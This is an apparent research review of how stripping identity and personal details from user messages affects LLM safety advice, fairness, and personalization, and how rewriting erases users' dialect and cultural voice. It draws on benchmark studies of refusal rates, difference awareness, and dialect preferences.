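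Removing identity cues can equalize refusals only if the model reacts to stated identity. Many newer models hardly do, at least on simple tasks, so there is little disparity for removal to reduce.

### When the safe answer depends on the user

Suppose someone writes, "I'm 70 and I take warfarin. My knee hurts. How much ibuprofen can I take?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. A safe answer tells the user not to take ibuprofen without first asking a doctor or pharmacist.

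If the middleware deletes the first sentence, the model receives "My knee hurts. How much ibuprofen can I take?" It will probably give the dose printed on the packet, which is fine for most adults but could put this user in hospital. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and adds that such painkillers can also harm people with poor kidney function.

A competent relevance check should keep the user's mention of warfarin, because the drug affects what else they can take. Identity-Robust Generation (IRG), the three-stage rewriting method from Zhang and colleagues, searches for education, religion, race, career, age and gender. It has no health category, so it would probably leave the warfarin in, but it might delete "I'm 70". The user's age also matters, because older people are more likely to bleed from ibuprofen even without warfarin.

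A harder case is the question "How long can a person go without eating?" *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim et al., 2025) points out that most people ask this out of ordinary curiosity, but a plain answer could worsen an eating disorder. If the user mentions the disorder, IRG's relevance check could still delete the mention if it considers only correctness, because the number of days doesn't depend on who is asking. But the disorder is the most important fact in the message, because it affects whether the model should give the number at all and what else it should say.

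The same problem arises when a user with a history of self-harm asks about medicines. Zhang and colleagues tested safety only with requests that a model should refuse no matter who asks, so IRG's good safety scores don't show how it would handle either case.

### Models that know the user's circumstances

Keeping a safety fact helps only if the model uses it. A test of this by In and colleagues used 157 user profiles made up of medical conditions and criminal records. They paired the profiles with 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people but risky from the user described. Another 429 requests came from a user with an ordinary profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. The model was supposed to fulfil those requests.

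The 18 models saw the profile and the request together. On average, they refused only 18.6% of the risky requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8%, and GPT-4o refused 31.9%. The average refusal rate was lowest, at 10.3%, for requests that risked physical health.

The models did better when In and colleagues split the task into two steps: the model first listed what it should avoid doing for this user, then answered with that list in its context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 83.5%, and it also fulfilled slightly more of the ordinary requests. The average score for 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

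The test probably makes the models look worse than they were. It counted only a refusal as safe, so an answer with a good warning could fail. In and colleagues also cut replies off after 100 tokens, which may have removed some warnings. Most models seemed to ignore the facts about the user, but deleting those facts might have done more harm than these scores suggest.

The test also rewards some refusals that look like discrimination. A model scores a point if it won't order beer for a pregnant user, who might be buying it for guests. It scores another if it won't explain how to light a fire quickly to someone with an arson conviction, who might be going camping. Haq and Saldías count refusals that depend on identity as harms, while In and colleagues count some of them as successes. Whether such a refusal is sensible depends on how directly the fact about the user affects the danger. Warfarin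 changes what ibuprofen does to the body, whereas an old conviction is only weak evidence of what someone intends.

### Models that don't

Newer models can give unsafe advice when they know nothing about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance without including any personal details. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular user whose profile it was given.

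The judge, o3, rated identical answers with and without the user's profile. For users with several serious problems at once, such as illness, debt and isolation, adding the profile lowered the rating from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few problems, the rating stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

Middleware that strips all personal details would make a model give everyone this kind of generic answer. A developer who checked the answers without looking at user profiles would conclude they were safe. An average over all users could also hide the problem, because the answers harm only a minority of them.

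In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question, such as an income of $35,000 or $15,000 of credit card debt. With five facts, the rating of answers to the most vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. Going by these ratings, software that deleted the five facts would lower the rating by nearly a point. Even with the facts, the answers scored about a point lower than they did for a generic user, presumably because five facts leave out a lot about a user.

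To choose the facts, Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals to rank them by how much they mattered for safe advice, and ordinary users to rank them by how likely they would be to mention them. For health questions, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average. If people behave as they say they would, the details they volunteer are mostly the ones that matter for safety, which is a good reason not to delete them casually.

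The exact size of these effects is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues used only 48 questions and didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts. Still, the ratings fell for vulnerable users with all three models and on both subjects.

A model could ask for a missing fact, but models rarely do. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, gave eight models photographs with questions about them, but withheld a user profile that made the obvious answer risky. In one example, a user with a nut allergy asks about a picture of baklava. The models answered straight away in 86% to 99% of cases.

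None of them scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any subject area without the profile, and all improved clearly with it. Some of that improvement comes from the test's design, because one of the five criteria rewards advice tailored to the user. Sun and colleagues also trained a small monitor to predict when a request needs more context before the model answers. It reached an AUC of 0.978, so middleware could use a similar monitor to decide when the chatbot should ask a question first.

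The problem also occurs outside health and money. *HelpBench* (2026) found potentially problematic advice in one in ten answers about privacy, safety and security, often because the model failed to consider the user's situation.

Personal details can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that harmless background in a chatbot's memory can make a harmful request look legitimate. Deleting that background would help, so designing a layer to keep every personal detail for safety's sake would also be a mistake.

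### Companies that look for signs of age

Researchers have been working on ways to remove age from messages, but chatbot companies have started trying to infer it. ChatGPT began predicting users' ages in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the safer settings.

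As of November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a user discusses among the signals used to predict age. The prediction can place an account in the teenage version even if the user gave a date of birth at sign-up.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes that version, which the company launched in August. Users get it automatically if the system estimates that they are under 18 or they state an age from 13 to 17. It has stronger safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. If students seem to be taking a shortcut with their homework, it steers them towards working through it step by step. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, now include tests of how the models behave with under-18s.

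OpenAI admits that the prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate in these descriptions. Even a fairly accurate system could misjudge many adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people. A third of the users it treats as teenagers would then be adults. These adults can restore full access by sending a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company, so an adult who never mentioned their age may have to prove it.

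Anthropic also plans to estimate from behaviour whether a Claude user is under 18, according to heise online's *Youth protection*. SQ Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed age checks on consumer accounts since July 2026.

In an assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, Claude often but not consistently asked for the user's age in sensitive conversations. When testers disclosed suicidal thoughts and then opened a new chat, Claude no longer had that information and could give them details about harmful substances. Middleware that deleted the disclosure from the conversation would create the same risk.

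Stripping age cues works against these protections. If another company's middleware deletes "I'm fifteen" before a message reaches OpenAI, it removes a sign of age that OpenAI might have used. In its own products, OpenAI could avoid this conflict by predicting the user's age from the original messages before rewriting them. The answering model could then apply a setting for users under 18 without knowing the user's exact age or school.

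### Letting a safety check read the original

The same idea could protect other users through a split design, in which the answering model receives only the rewritten message and a separate safety check reads the original. Suppose the user on warfarin also mentions being Muslim, and the middleware correctly deletes the religion but wrongly deletes the warfarin. The answering model then drafts a reply recommending the ordinary dose of ibuprofen. The safety check compares this draft with the original message, finds the warfarin, and either adds a warning or has the model answer again without recommending ibuprofen.

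The check has to cover the draft as well as the message. Asking about ibuprofen is fine, so checking only the question would give no reason to block it.

A split design could easily move the bias from one model to another. If Gemma 3 did the checking, it might withhold more replies from users who said they were Black. The developer could reduce this risk by showing the checking model only the user's age and health details, along with the question. Software would still have to pick out those details, but it could keep any that might be relevant, since the answering model would never see them.

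The check's instructions can also reveal what the rewriting removed. A model instructed not to recommend alcohol, raw fish or ibuprofen can infer that the user is pregnant. That may be acceptable, because the instructions reveal one relevant fact and leave out the user's other personal details.

IRG contains part of this design but would defeat its purpose. Its third stage reintroduces the user's identity to adjust the style but rejects any change of meaning, so it would block a warning about warfarin.

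Nobody appears to have tested the full split design. The closest test is of PSG-Agent, which Wu and colleagues built to protect users of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions). One component extracts a profile from the user's past chats, and a second turns it into safety rules for that person. Others check the agent's plan and final reply against those rules.

The test used about 2,900 requests that should be allowed for some users and refused for others. GPT-4o was right 61.9% of the time when it saw only the request, and 61.7% when it also saw the chat history. PSG-Agent, which also ran on GPT-4o, was right 79.7% of the time. It refused 62% of the requests it should have refused, while GPT-4o refused 25% when it saw only the request.

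The chat history alone made no difference, so the improvement probably came from extracting the relevant facts and turning them into rules. The two-step prompt from In and colleagues worked in much the same way. The profile extraction was most accurate for health and psychological conditions, at 89%, compared with 68% for age, gender and marital status.

These results support a separate safety check, but they don't yet support the split design. GPT-4o generated most of the requests and all of the chat histories, which may have made the facts easier for PSG-Agent to find. More importantly, the agent worked from the user's original request. The test therefore can't show whether a safety check would catch mistakes introduced by rewriting, or whether combining rewriting with a safety check would treat users of different races more equally.

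A developer could test this by adding a stated race to In and colleagues' requests and comparing the split design with a simpler rule, in which the middleware deletes race and religion when they are irrelevant but always keeps age, pregnancy, illness, medication and any history of self-harm. The simpler rule needs no second model, and it would delete the mention of warfarin only if the middleware failed to recognize it as a medicine. The split design would be worth adding a second model only if keeping those health details made the model's other answers worse.

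## When the right answer depends on who is asking

Disease rates, laws and customs differ between groups, so the right answer to some questions depends on who is asking. Removing identity cues can lead a model to give everyone the same answer, which can be less helpful or wrong for some users even when nobody is in danger.

### Averaging two different groups

Suppose a condition affects 12% of one group and 2% of a second group of the same size, and doctors advise testing anyone whose risk is above 10%. An adviser who knows the user's group recommends the test to the first group only. An adviser who can't see the group has to use the average:

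$$\frac{12\% + 2\%}{2} = 7\%$$

Because 7% is below the threshold, the blind adviser recommends the test to nobody. In groups of 1,000 people each, 120 people in the first group and 20 in the second have the condition. If everyone follows the advice and the test is accurate, the informed adviser finds 120 of the 140 cases and the blind adviser finds none. The blind adviser treats the groups identically, which fails the first group because its members should have been tested. If the threshold were 5%, the blind adviser would recommend the test to everyone, including the 1,000 people in the second group, whose 2% risk is too low to warrant it.

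Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, make a similar case against blinding algorithms to race. They argue that concern for fairness can change how people use a prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but shouldn't change the prediction itself. In the example, the estimates should stay at 12% and 2%, and anyone who thinks the second group deserves more testing can lower its threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues use college admissions to show that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency. The informed adviser also improves both, by finding more cases and giving the first group the test it needs.

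Diabetes screening in the United States is one example. In 2022, national guidelines recommended screening from age 35 for adults with a body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more. According to Healio's *diabetes screening based on race ethnicity may lead to more equitable care* (2022), researchers proposed offering screening at a BMI of 20 to Asian Americans and about 18.5 to Black and Hispanic Americans. One of them called a single threshold "deeply inequitable". If a user says she is Asian American and asks whether to get tested, a layer that removes "Asian American" from her message could change the advice.

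The worked example exaggerates how much blindness usually worsens advice, because the adviser knows only each person's group. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated the effect of leaving out race when predicting heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, using US data that also included facts such as age, smoking and family history. Without race, the risk estimates were much less accurate for some groups, and were too low for Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, for example. Yet 95% to 98% of people would have received the same recommendation with or without race.

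Most of the others were close to the threshold, where a test does little more good than harm. In the worked example, a 10% threshold implies that one test does a tenth as much harm as finding one case does good. Testing the first group therefore brings 120 units of benefit and 100 of harm, a net gain of only 20.

On the same kind of scale, Coots and colleagues found that including race added at most 17 units per 10,000 people in any racial group. The gain was larger when treatment was scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get statins, the model without race would yield 533 units per 10,000 Black patients, and including race would add about 80 more. These figures assume that the models that include race are accurate.

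A chatbot doesn't ration treatments such as statins, so removing race from a question about screening may do little harm if the user also gives their weight, smoking habits and family history. But many messages contain much less information than a medical record, and the less information the model has, the closer its advice comes to advice based only on the average person.

### Recognizing a real difference

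Law and custom also treat groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models recognize these differences. They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer singles out a group in half the questions and treats both groups the same in the rest.

Four benchmarks are descriptive, meaning their answers are matters of fact. They cover religion in different countries, who is overrepresented in which occupations, US discrimination law, and persecution as grounds for asylum. One legal question concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear. The shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it must accommodate a hijab.

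The other four are normative, so their answers depend on values. Their questions are about which assumption about a person is more harmful, which offensive phrase is more harmful, whether a group needs help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid a cultural practice such as wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

Two scores summarize the results:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

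On questions where the groups differ, $A$ is the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the number of times it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the number of times it says there is no difference. On questions where the groups should be treated alike, $D$ and $E$ are the numbers of times it wrongly picks one group or the other. Suppose a model has $A = 600$, $B = 50$, $C = 350$ and $D + E = 200$. Its DiffAware score, $A/(A+B+C)$, is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware score, $A/(A+D+E)$, is 600/800, or 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.33 on both.

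A model can identify a stereotype without applying it. In one scenario, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model is asked who couldn't understand the discussion. BBQ, an older fairness test, checks whether the model assumes it was the man in the wheelchair. Wang and colleagues instead ask the model whether it would be more harmful to assume this about him or about the other man. To answer correctly, the model has to identify the stereotype about disabled people and why it is harmful. Their CtxtAware measure, in contrast, penalizes a model for finding a difference where there is none, rather than for missing one that matters.

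Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two ordinary fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Ordinary tests miss this weakness because most reward identical treatment. A model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks that the researchers reviewed. Models with more general knowledge scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

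Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their DiffAware scores. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was, so lack of knowledge can't explain the error. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

The normative scores are harder to interpret. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or White management analysts, and the expected answer is Black. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose neither, and so might a model trained to avoid political disputes. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of the values behind such questions, and recommend against averaging the benchmarks.

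Scores also depend heavily on the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B with 22 combinations of prompt settings. The model's DiffAware score on the affirmative action questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. But its score on the questions about harmful assumptions never rose above 0.14, so an unlucky choice of prompt doesn't explain that failure.

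Models may often be able to recognize these differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering. On the normative benchmarks, this gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. In most of the other 12, the only better method was showing the model worked examples from the same benchmark.

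A model can raise its DiffAware score by treating groups differently in every case, so a higher score alone doesn't prove better judgment. With the two-step method, the model sometimes made its mistake in the first step instead, where it wrongly classified group membership as irrelevant. Even when the researchers supplied the correct first decision, the final answers didn't always improve.

All these questions are about groups, and none depends on the user's identity. A layer that removes only the user's identity would leave "synagogue" and "hijab" in place. The results are a stronger warning against general instructions to ignore identity, and against relevance checks that delete group terms from the question, than against this kind of layer.

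### When a model doesn't notice race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive, can leave it less aware of race and more biased. They compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. They used explicit prompts to ask how much the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", and implicit prompts to have it pair such words itself. Random pairing would put "black" with the negative word half the time.

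Alignment cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on explicit prompts but raised it from 64.1% to 91.4% on implicit prompts.

The aligned model seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colours. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the rate was almost the same, at 93.6%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the words, the rate fell to 38.5%. The researchers also examined the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B, which represented the two words about equally as races and colours before alignment but mainly as colours afterwards. Sun, Mao and colleagues suggest that a model's safeguards against racism don't take effect unless it detects that race is involved.

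They reduced the bias by making the model more likely to treat "black" and "white" as races. They took the internal activity that the two words produced in a prompt about race and inserted it while Llama 3 8B answered the implicit prompts. The rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as races lowered it to about 42%. Biased answers to explicit prompts also became rarer. The training had small side effects when it changed only the model's early layers, but when it changed all the layers, about 17% of responses to one set of questions failed to give a clear answer.

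The experiment shows that suppressing a concept is different from removing a bias. It is weaker evidence that alignment makes models more prejudiced against Black people. If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect English's use of black for bad and white for good. Sun, Mao and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. When names made race clear, the aligned model chose the Black name for the negative word less than half the time.

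The study also didn't test deletion, since the words stayed in the prompt. But it suggests that if a layer deletes "I'm Black" and leaves the rest of a message in African American English, the model might apply stereotypes about the dialect without the safeguards that a mention of race would trigger. This is consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models describe African Americans favorably but judge their dialect harshly. However, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the judgments harsher, so leaving the label in isn't a reliable fix.

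### What a stated identity adds

Telling a model who the user is can improve its answers as well as harm them. Vijjini and colleagues tested 31 identities and found that the effect depended on the model. On general-knowledge questions, every identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, while adding an identity tended to raise GPT-4o's. Most identities made Llama 3.1 70B noticeably less accurate. On harmful requests, every identity made GPT-3.5 refuse more often, and saying that the user was a minor typically made models safer.

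Removing identity cues could therefore make a model like GPT-4o slightly less accurate. But the accuracy gained from these cues can't come from useful information about the user, because a school history question has the same answer for a Hindu and an atheist. The gain is a quirk of the model, and a developer might get the same benefit from some other change to the prompt. The safety gain for minors is different, because the right response can depend on the user's age.

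Models can also mistake the user's stated identity for their own, as happened with some wordings in Vijjini and colleagues' tests. When the user was a senior citizen, one model began its answer to a maths problem with "Let's see, my dear".

The best argument for keeping a stated identity is that it can correct a model's wrong guess, but stereotypes elsewhere in the conversation can override it. Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote conversations in which users stated their gender, race, age or social status and then mentioned food, hobbies or traits stereotypically associated with another group. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. For white users with interests associated with another racial group, probes of Gemma 2 indicated that group more than half the time.

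Gemma's stories and recommendations also changed. When a user's interests clashed with their stated gender, Gemma mentioned the gender stereotypically associated with those interests more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

These conversations covered six stereotyped topics in a row, which few real users would do. Still, the stated identity usually reduced the effect of the stereotypes, and a layer that removes identity cues would delete that statement. Suppose a man says he is a man and asks about clothing design, a hobby that models associate with women. If the layer deletes "I'm a man" as irrelevant but keeps the question about clothing design, the model is more likely to assume he is a woman.

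Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected such mistakes by pushing the model's internal activity towards the user's stated identity. Pushing it towards no identity had failed, so stating an identity may be more useful than leaving it out when the rest of the conversation suggests the wrong one.

### Requested and assumed personalization

Personalization, or adapting an answer to the user, is requested when the user asks for it and assumed when the model infers from identity cues what the user probably wants. A user who asks "I'm vegetarian, what should I cook tonight?" is requesting a meal without meat. If the user says "I'm Hindu" instead, a model that leaves out meat is guessing, since many Hindus eat it. If the only cue is an earlier question about how to decorate for Diwali, the model is guessing both the religion and the diet.

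If a user asking for a recipe says they are vegetarian, a layer that removes identity cues should keep that detail. It is harder to decide what to do when the user says they are Hindu. They may have mentioned their religion because it affects what they eat, so deleting it could lead the model to suggest beef stew, but keeping it could lead the model to stereotype them. The best reply would probably offer a few dishes and ask whether the user avoids any foods.

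Assumed personalization can be convenient when the model guesses correctly, but users often can't tell that it has guessed. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) objects that guessing from identity reduces a person to a set of features, can reinforce existing biases, and could help someone persuade users to change their behaviour. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether that inference affects the answer.

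*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure assumed personalization by comparing a model's recommendations after two nearly identical conversations. Both conversations have five turns on the same topics, but in one, every turn includes a cultural reference, food, hobby or habit that suggests the user's race, gender or age. At the end of each conversation, the user asks for five films. Since neither user has said anything about films, a consistent difference between the lists suggests that the model has guessed the user's tastes from the cues.

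How much a model adjusts to the user also depends on the kind of cue. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that process speech directly and found that they made little use of age and gender cues in the voice. When the input stated that the speaker was a child, most models adapted their answers easily, though they had more trouble adapting to adults. A product for children would therefore do better to request simple answers explicitly than to rely on the model to detect a young voice.

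### Stating preferences instead of identity

If identity matters mainly as a hint about what someone wants or needs, users could list their preferences and needs directly in a profile. A user might enter that they prefer plain English, eat no pork and work in New Hampshire. The layer would remove identity cues from the message and add only the relevant settings, such as the dietary restriction for a recipe request or the work location for a question about overtime.

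Preferences that users state are more accurate than those a model infers from their identity. A "no pork" setting works for Muslims and Jews who avoid pork and for people who dislike it, without restricting a Muslim who eats it. "Explain this in short sentences" helps a tired lawyer as much as a child. Users can also change a setting more easily than they can get a model to stop assuming something about them.

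Preferences can still reveal identity. "No pork and no alcohol" suggests a Muslim user, so the software shouldn't attach that preference to a question about tax. Matching a labelled setting to a topic should be easier than deciding whether each phrase in a free-form message is relevant, but the software will sometimes supply the wrong setting. Someone who lives in Vermont and works in New Hampshire may have Vermont in their profile, even though New Hampshire law usually governs their overtime. What the user writes in the message should therefore override the stored setting.

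No published test seems to have compared stated diets or jurisdictions with identity cues. The closest evidence comes from *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. In one group, the chatbot had no information about participants from earlier sessions. In another, it received summaries of their previous conversations, and in a third, a summary of their answers to a survey about their background, personality and daily life.

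People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed mostly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalized. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information, and these effects differed depending on whether the chatbot was personalized from a survey or from memory. So a developer who replaces a chatbot's memory with a profile can't assume that users will behave the same way.

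The study didn't measure whether the advice was correct. Its survey asked for far more than a few preferences and took paid participants a median of 26 minutes. The researchers also excluded 82 people whose answers were too sparse or too uniform to build a useful profile. Ordinary users would probably fill in much less, so a practical profile would need to be short and work with most fields empty.

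Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study in which people preferred models trained on their past choices over models that received information about them in a prompt. People may be better at recognizing an answer they like than at describing it in advance.

Preferences can't replace every use of identity. In the example of the two groups, nobody can express a 12% risk as a preference. A user might know a more direct risk factor, such as a parent's diagnosis, which would often be better evidence than group membership. If the user knows only their group, the message has to keep it for the advice to be right.

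## What rewriting does to the user's own voice

Even an accurate rewrite replaces the user's words with someone else's. How much that matters depends on where the new words end up. If only the model reads them, the user may never notice, but the new wording can also change the tone of the model's reply or appear in a message the user sends under their own name.

### Where the rewritten words end up

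Suppose a tenant in Pune asks a chatbot what to do because "the tap in kitchen is leaking since Monday". The software changes this to "the kitchen tap has been leaking since Monday", and the model explains how to replace a washer. The tenant doesn't see the rewrite and gets the same advice as anyone else.

Rewriting a user's message might change the tone of the reply, because models partly match the style of the message they receive. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this matching in *Answering in the User's Variety*, using 287 requests, each written in standard English and in several other varieties. They counted dialect features in the replies, leaving out phrases the model had copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies to the two versions differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means the replies didn't differ.

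Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for African American English (AAE), 0.09 to 0.21 for British spelling, and 0.12 to 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin. AAE speakers already get replies in standard English, so translating their AAE before the model reads it would hardly change the style of the reply. Pidgin speakers would lose more, because these chatbots partly answer them in Pidgin.

The biggest change comes when the rewritten words are part of the result. Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot to correct the spelling in a note to the landlord:

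> Respected Sir,
> The tap in kitchen is leeking since Monday. Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest.

If the software standardizes the whole message first, the tenant may get this:

> Hello,
> The kitchen tap has been leaking since Monday. Please fix it and reply as soon as possible.

The tenant wanted one word corrected and got a blunter letter. "Respected Sir" and "kindly" are ordinary courtesies in Indian business English, but the rewriting removed them before the draft reached the model, so the model can't restore them. The software should rewrite only the instruction and pass the draft on unchanged. That doesn't work if the user types only "tell my landlord the tap is leaking", because the request is then the model's only sample of how the user writes.

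### Cultural ghosting

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, call the loss of such phrases "cultural ghosting". They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, of which 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and 539 in American English for comparison. They also listed 108 markers of the three non-American varieties. Some are words, such as "prepone" (to move something earlier), and some are grammatical, such as "discuss about". Others are pragmatic, meaning they convey politeness or social position, such as "kindly" in India and "lah" in Singapore.

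Five small open models rewrote every text under three different instructions. To measure what disappeared, Navneet and colleagues used an identity erasure rate:

$$\text{IER} = \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{output}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of markers in the text. "Kindly do the needful and revert back" has three, so if only "revert back" remains, the rate is 2/3. A second score measures how similar the two texts are in meaning by comparing their numerical representations, where 1 means the same meaning.

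| Instruction to the model | Average erasure rate (%) | Average similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Make the text more professional and grammatically correct | 11.6 | 0.742 |
| Improve clarity and grammar | 9.3 | 0.750 |
| Improve clarity and grammar, but preserve cultural voice and regional expressions | 8.2 | 0.755 |

These averages make the loss look much smaller than it was. The collection contains only 624 markers, so more than half of the texts can't have any, and the averages seem to include those texts as having lost nothing. When told to make the texts more professional, the models removed 53.1% of the markers, including 71.5% of the pragmatic markers, 56.3% of the grammatical ones and 37.1% of the lexical ones.

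Someone who asks for a more professional email may be glad to lose the phrase "revert back". Erasure is harder to defend under the second instruction, which asked only for clarity and grammar but still produced about four-fifths as much.

Asking the models to preserve regional expressions lowered the average erasure rate by 29%. If the same reduction applied to the 53.1%, the models would still have removed more than a third of the markers. In Mistral-7B's rewrites, the share of cases in which a marker stayed but lost its social function also rose, from 8% to 23%. For example, "kindly" might remain as a general polite word but no longer show respect to a superior. Forcing a model to copy the marked phrases worked better, cutting erasure by 47% in a trial with 200 texts.

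Navneet and colleagues conclude that models can keep a writer's voice without losing meaning. Their comparison of instructions supports this, but their comparison of models doesn't. Qwen3-8B erased the least, at 3.5%, but its rewrites were also the least similar in meaning to the originals, at 0.589. Mistral-7B erased the most, at 20.5%, and its rewrites were the most similar, at 0.857. Qwen3 may have kept the markers while changing much of the text around them.

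The study doesn't give erasure rates for each variety of English, so it can't show whether rewriting erases Nigerian English more often than Indian English. The researchers also didn't ask speakers of these varieties whether they minded the changes.

The details a writer chooses to mention can disappear too. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared essays that Indian participants wrote with and without AI suggestions. People writing about Diwali without suggestions described its religious context and rituals of worship, but the essays written with suggestions lacked those details and presented Diwali as a generic celebration. With suggestions, descriptions of biryani also left out its regional versions and added words like "rich" and "flavorful".

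Prose that sounds like a chatbot's can also make readers suspicious. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, describes a 2024 post in which the American investor Paul Graham took the word "delve" in an email to him as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school. In a large collection of online news, "delve into" became nearly three times as common in 2023, but it was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not Nigeria. People whose natural English resembles a chatbot's already face this suspicion, and software that standardizes drafts could expose others to it over words they didn't choose.

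### What speakers want

Many speakers of minority dialects want software to understand their dialect but not imitate it. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, had 498 AAE speakers watch two short videos and answer hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated chatbot offered suggestions in standard English for one video and in AAE for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or rely on their own memory.

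Participants relied on the standard English chatbot slightly more. They also trusted it more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating. These differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, but when participants had to choose between the two chatbots, they clearly preferred the standard English one. One said that the African American English (AAE) version "sounds like a joke and not natural".

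A parallel test with 487 speakers of Queer slang found no clear preference for or against a chatbot that used their slang. They felt more connected to that chatbot but also more frustrated by it. One enjoyed being called "diva", while others thought the chatbot was mocking them.

The experiment may understate the appeal of AAE. The chatbot used AAE even though the questions were in standard English. GPT-4 wrote the AAE phrases, so some participants may have been rejecting a poor imitation.

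Better imitation probably wouldn't solve the problem, though. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE -- But When Should it?*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to judge passages in which three models continued real interviews and tweets. When the prompt included a few genuine examples, the models' AAE seemed about as authentic as the transcribed speech, and on average the judges didn't find it offensive.

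In a survey of 104 Black Americans, most wanted software to use standard English or give them an option to switch. Respondents favoured standard English most strongly for completing emails, and were more willing to let the software match their dialect automatically in text messages.

Interviews help explain these preferences. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues asked 13 Black Americans to write some gossip as if texting a best friend, then had ChatGPT continue it in the same style. One participant compared the result to dialogue from 1970s films and called it "almost disrespectful". Two others thought that using African American English would make such tools more inclusive.

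Participants also disliked having their words corrected. Autocorrect changed their slang, and word processors underlined their names as mistakes. But many valued help with sounding professional at work, which one described as getting a foot through the door. The researchers recruited partly through the lead author's social networks, and most participants had degrees, so the interviews show a range of views but not how common each is.

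People may welcome some local features and not others. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of six national varieties, including Irish, Indian and Nigerian English, to compare two chatbot replies. The first used local spelling and vocabulary but only the local grammar that linguists considered suitable for a chatbot. The second also copied the grammar and fillers that people use, such as "youse" and "like". On average, the speakers preferred the first reply in 81% of pairs and the second in 4%. Neither reply was in plain American English, so the test can't show whether the speakers would have preferred that.

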